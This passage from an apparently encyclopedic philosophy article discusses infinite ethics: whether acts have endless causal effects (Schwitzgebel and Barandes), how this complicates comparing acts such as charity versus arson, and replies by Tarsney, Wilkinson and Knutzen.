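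The evidential view can also matter to people who doubt it. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that if it is correct, our choices affect what we should expect at infinitely many places. Someone who gave the view a 1% chance of being correct, and treated this like any other uncertainty, would multiply an infinite amount by 1%. The result is still infinite, so it would outweigh any finite local effect.

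### Acts with endless effects

Your choice might also cause things to happen to infinitely many people. Schwitzgebel's 2021 blog post *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* follows a photon that bounces off a raised hand and escapes into space. In Schwitzgebel's later paper, a photon from this chain of events enters a black hole and very slightly increases its mass, which changes the paths of other photons. Long after the stars we know have died, one of those photons reaches a telescope in a new galaxy and triggers an alert. An astronomer publishes the discovery and wins a prize, and as a result different children are born. The chance of this in any one galaxy is tiny, but an endless future provides infinitely many opportunities.

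In a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel and the physicist and philosopher Jacob Barandes conclude that almost everything you do causes almost every kind of event that physics allows. They mean "cause" in the weak sense that an unbroken physical chain leads from the act to the event, and the event would not have happened without the act. For example, a movement of your hand leads to an astronomer winning a prize that she would not otherwise have won. Keeping your hand still would also have had endless effects, but different ones.

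Schwitzgebel and Barandes's argument requires infinitely many galaxies in our future that influences from here can reach, which infinite space alone does not guarantee. They expect random fluctuations to produce these galaxies after the present stars burn out, at a rate that doesn't keep falling. They acknowledge that this would not happen if empty space settled into an unchanging state, as Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued it would. They mention new big bangs and endless cycles as other possible sources of galaxies. However, Schwitzgebel also describes a universe that collapses and starts again in exactly the same way whatever anyone did before, so the effects of our acts would end at the collapse even though the universe would last for ever.

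If our acts have endless effects, they become harder to compare. Schwitzgebel contrasts giving money to a good charity with burning it to set fire to the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog. Suppose the gift is better by 1,000 units in the short term, and that each later effect changes its lead by one unit, up or down, with even odds. After a million changes, their typical net effect is about 1,000 units, as large as the original lead. After 100 million, it is about 10,000. With probability 1, the lead will switch between the two acts infinitely often, so a rule that favours the act whose total stays ahead for ever can't rank the gift above the arson. Comparing averages doesn't help either, because 1,000 units make no difference to an average over infinitely many effects.

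Tarsney and Wilkinson can still rank the two acts by their expected results. We have no idea which act will turn out better for any given place in the distant future, so they treat the chances there as the same for both. The expected difference at each of those places is then zero, and the gift is better by 1,000. Schwitzgebel considers a similar move and rejects it because subtracting one infinite series from another can lead to absurd results. But Tarsney and Wilkinson subtract only finite amounts, one place at a time, so this objection doesn't seem to apply to them.

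Tarsney and Wilkinson's method requires the chances to be exactly equal. If the arson improved the expected result by a trillionth of a unit at each of infinitely many later places, it would count as infinitely better than the gift. Bostrom doubts that our probabilities for far-fetched infinite outcomes ever balance exactly, since they depend partly on hunches. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that some acts may change the chances at infinitely many places. For example, an act that makes humanity more likely to survive might also make our descendants more likely to create new universes. They think some acts of this kind may be impossible to compare with their alternatives.

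Schwitzgebel suggests avoiding the problem by giving less weight to an act's distant consequences or by limiting which consequences count, though he doubts that any such policy will be elegant. Someone who thinks endless effects are unlikely still needs a policy, because even a 0.01% chance of an undefined total makes the whole calculation undefined.

Knutzen applies his argument only to finite histories. He finds it hard to believe that our acts could have infinite effects if the universe is heading for a cold, lifeless state, but he cites Schwitzgebel and Barandes for the opposite view. If they are right, his second premise can't be extended to histories that never end. Suppose the future of our region includes one fair coin toss every year, for ever. If other regions develop independently, the chance that any given one matches every result is zero, as with the endless pairs of cells in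 the random grid. So with probability 1 none of them shares our entire future, even if there are infinitely many. By helping Ayumi, you would then bring about an endless history that would otherwise have occurred nowhere.

This would be a global difference of a sort, but you couldn't use it to make the universe better. You couldn't tell whether the endless history you had started was better than the one you had prevented, except in the small part you could foresee. The frequencies of all finite histories would also be unchanged.

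Endless effects are a bigger problem for the advice to promote value "around here", if that means everywhere we can affect. That region would include infinitely many future galaxies. Duplicates of Ayumi would get help in some of them and not in others, with the same frequencies whatever you did now, so the advice would fail for the same reason as the advice to promote value in the whole universe. To be useful, "around here" has to cover only the effects we can predict, such as what happens to Ayumi herself.
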